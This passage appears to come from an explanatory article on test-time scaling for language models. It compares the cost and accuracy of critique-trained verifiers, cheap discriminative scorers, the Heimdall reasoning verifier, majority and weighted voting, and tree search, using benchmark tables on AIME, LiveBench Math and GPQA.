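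The critiques helped more when the system could decline to answer. Yang and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the critique-trained verifier scored 32.7 with the smaller generator, compared with 17.6 for the reward model.

### Which verifier is worth its cost?

Compute spent on checking answers can't be used to generate more of them. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared these two uses in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model generated the answers. They were checked either by a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to score right answers above wrong ones, or by Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter verifier that uses more compute and writes out its reasoning.

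For 32 answers to an AIME 2025 problem, scoring with the small model added 2 per cent to the computation, while a single round of checks by Heimdall took about 1.55 times as much computation as generating the answers. The difference in running time was larger. On one graphics processor, generation took 24 minutes, scoring with the small model took 1.7 seconds, and two rounds of Heimdall took 57 minutes.

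The cheap scorer was not good enough to pick an answer by itself, so Montgomery and colleagues combined it with voting. Their weighted vote adds up scores by final answer, as Snell and colleagues' method did. With 32 answers, the results were:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Re-ranking | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
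| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |

Plain re-ranking lost to a majority vote on three of the four benchmarks. A vote protects against a single wrong answer with a very high score. Xu and colleagues did not compare their search with a weighted vote, so on the maths problems it may have beaten a weaker baseline than they could have used. Voting works only where final answers can be matched, which excludes most programs and proofs.

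On AIME 2025, the low-compute scorer combined with voting beat Heimdall at every budget below 22.5 minutes per problem, by as much as 15.3 points. When the budget was measured in computation instead of time, Heimdall overtook it at the point where the same computation could produce either about 35 answers with low-compute scores or about nine answers that Heimdall checks twice each. Beyond that point, better verdicts helped more than further answers, which added little.

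### Does a better verifier help search more than re-ranking?

The most direct evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who changed the verifier. The trained scorer added 14.0 points to re-ranking and between 13.6 and 17.3 points to the five kinds of search, so most of the benefit did not depend on searching. Garg, Yang, Montgomery and their colleagues did not test tree search.

In the earlier three-step example, greater accuracy does help search more. Raising the verifier from 90 to 95 per cent adds 17 points to tree search's chance of success and 7 to that of re-ranking five answers. But if the extra accuracy comes from reasoning, search also pays for it more often. Suppose each reasoned verdict costs 1.55 times as much as an answer, as Heimdall's did. Tree search generates the equivalent of 12 answers and needs 22 verdicts, so it costs as much as generating 46 answers. The same budget could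 buy any of these:

| Method | Verifier accuracy | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, reasoning verifier | 95% | 0.72 |
| Re-ranking 45 answers, cheap scorer | 90% | 0.79 |
| Re-ranking 18 answers, reasoning verifier | 95% | 0.89 |

The better verifier is worth buying here, but for re-ranking.

The result reverses on the ten-step problem in which only one answer in 1,024 is right. If the verifier can judge each step directly, raising its accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent increases search's chance of success from 0.35 to 0.60. The same improvement increases the limit on re-ranking's chance of success only from 0.009 to 0.018.
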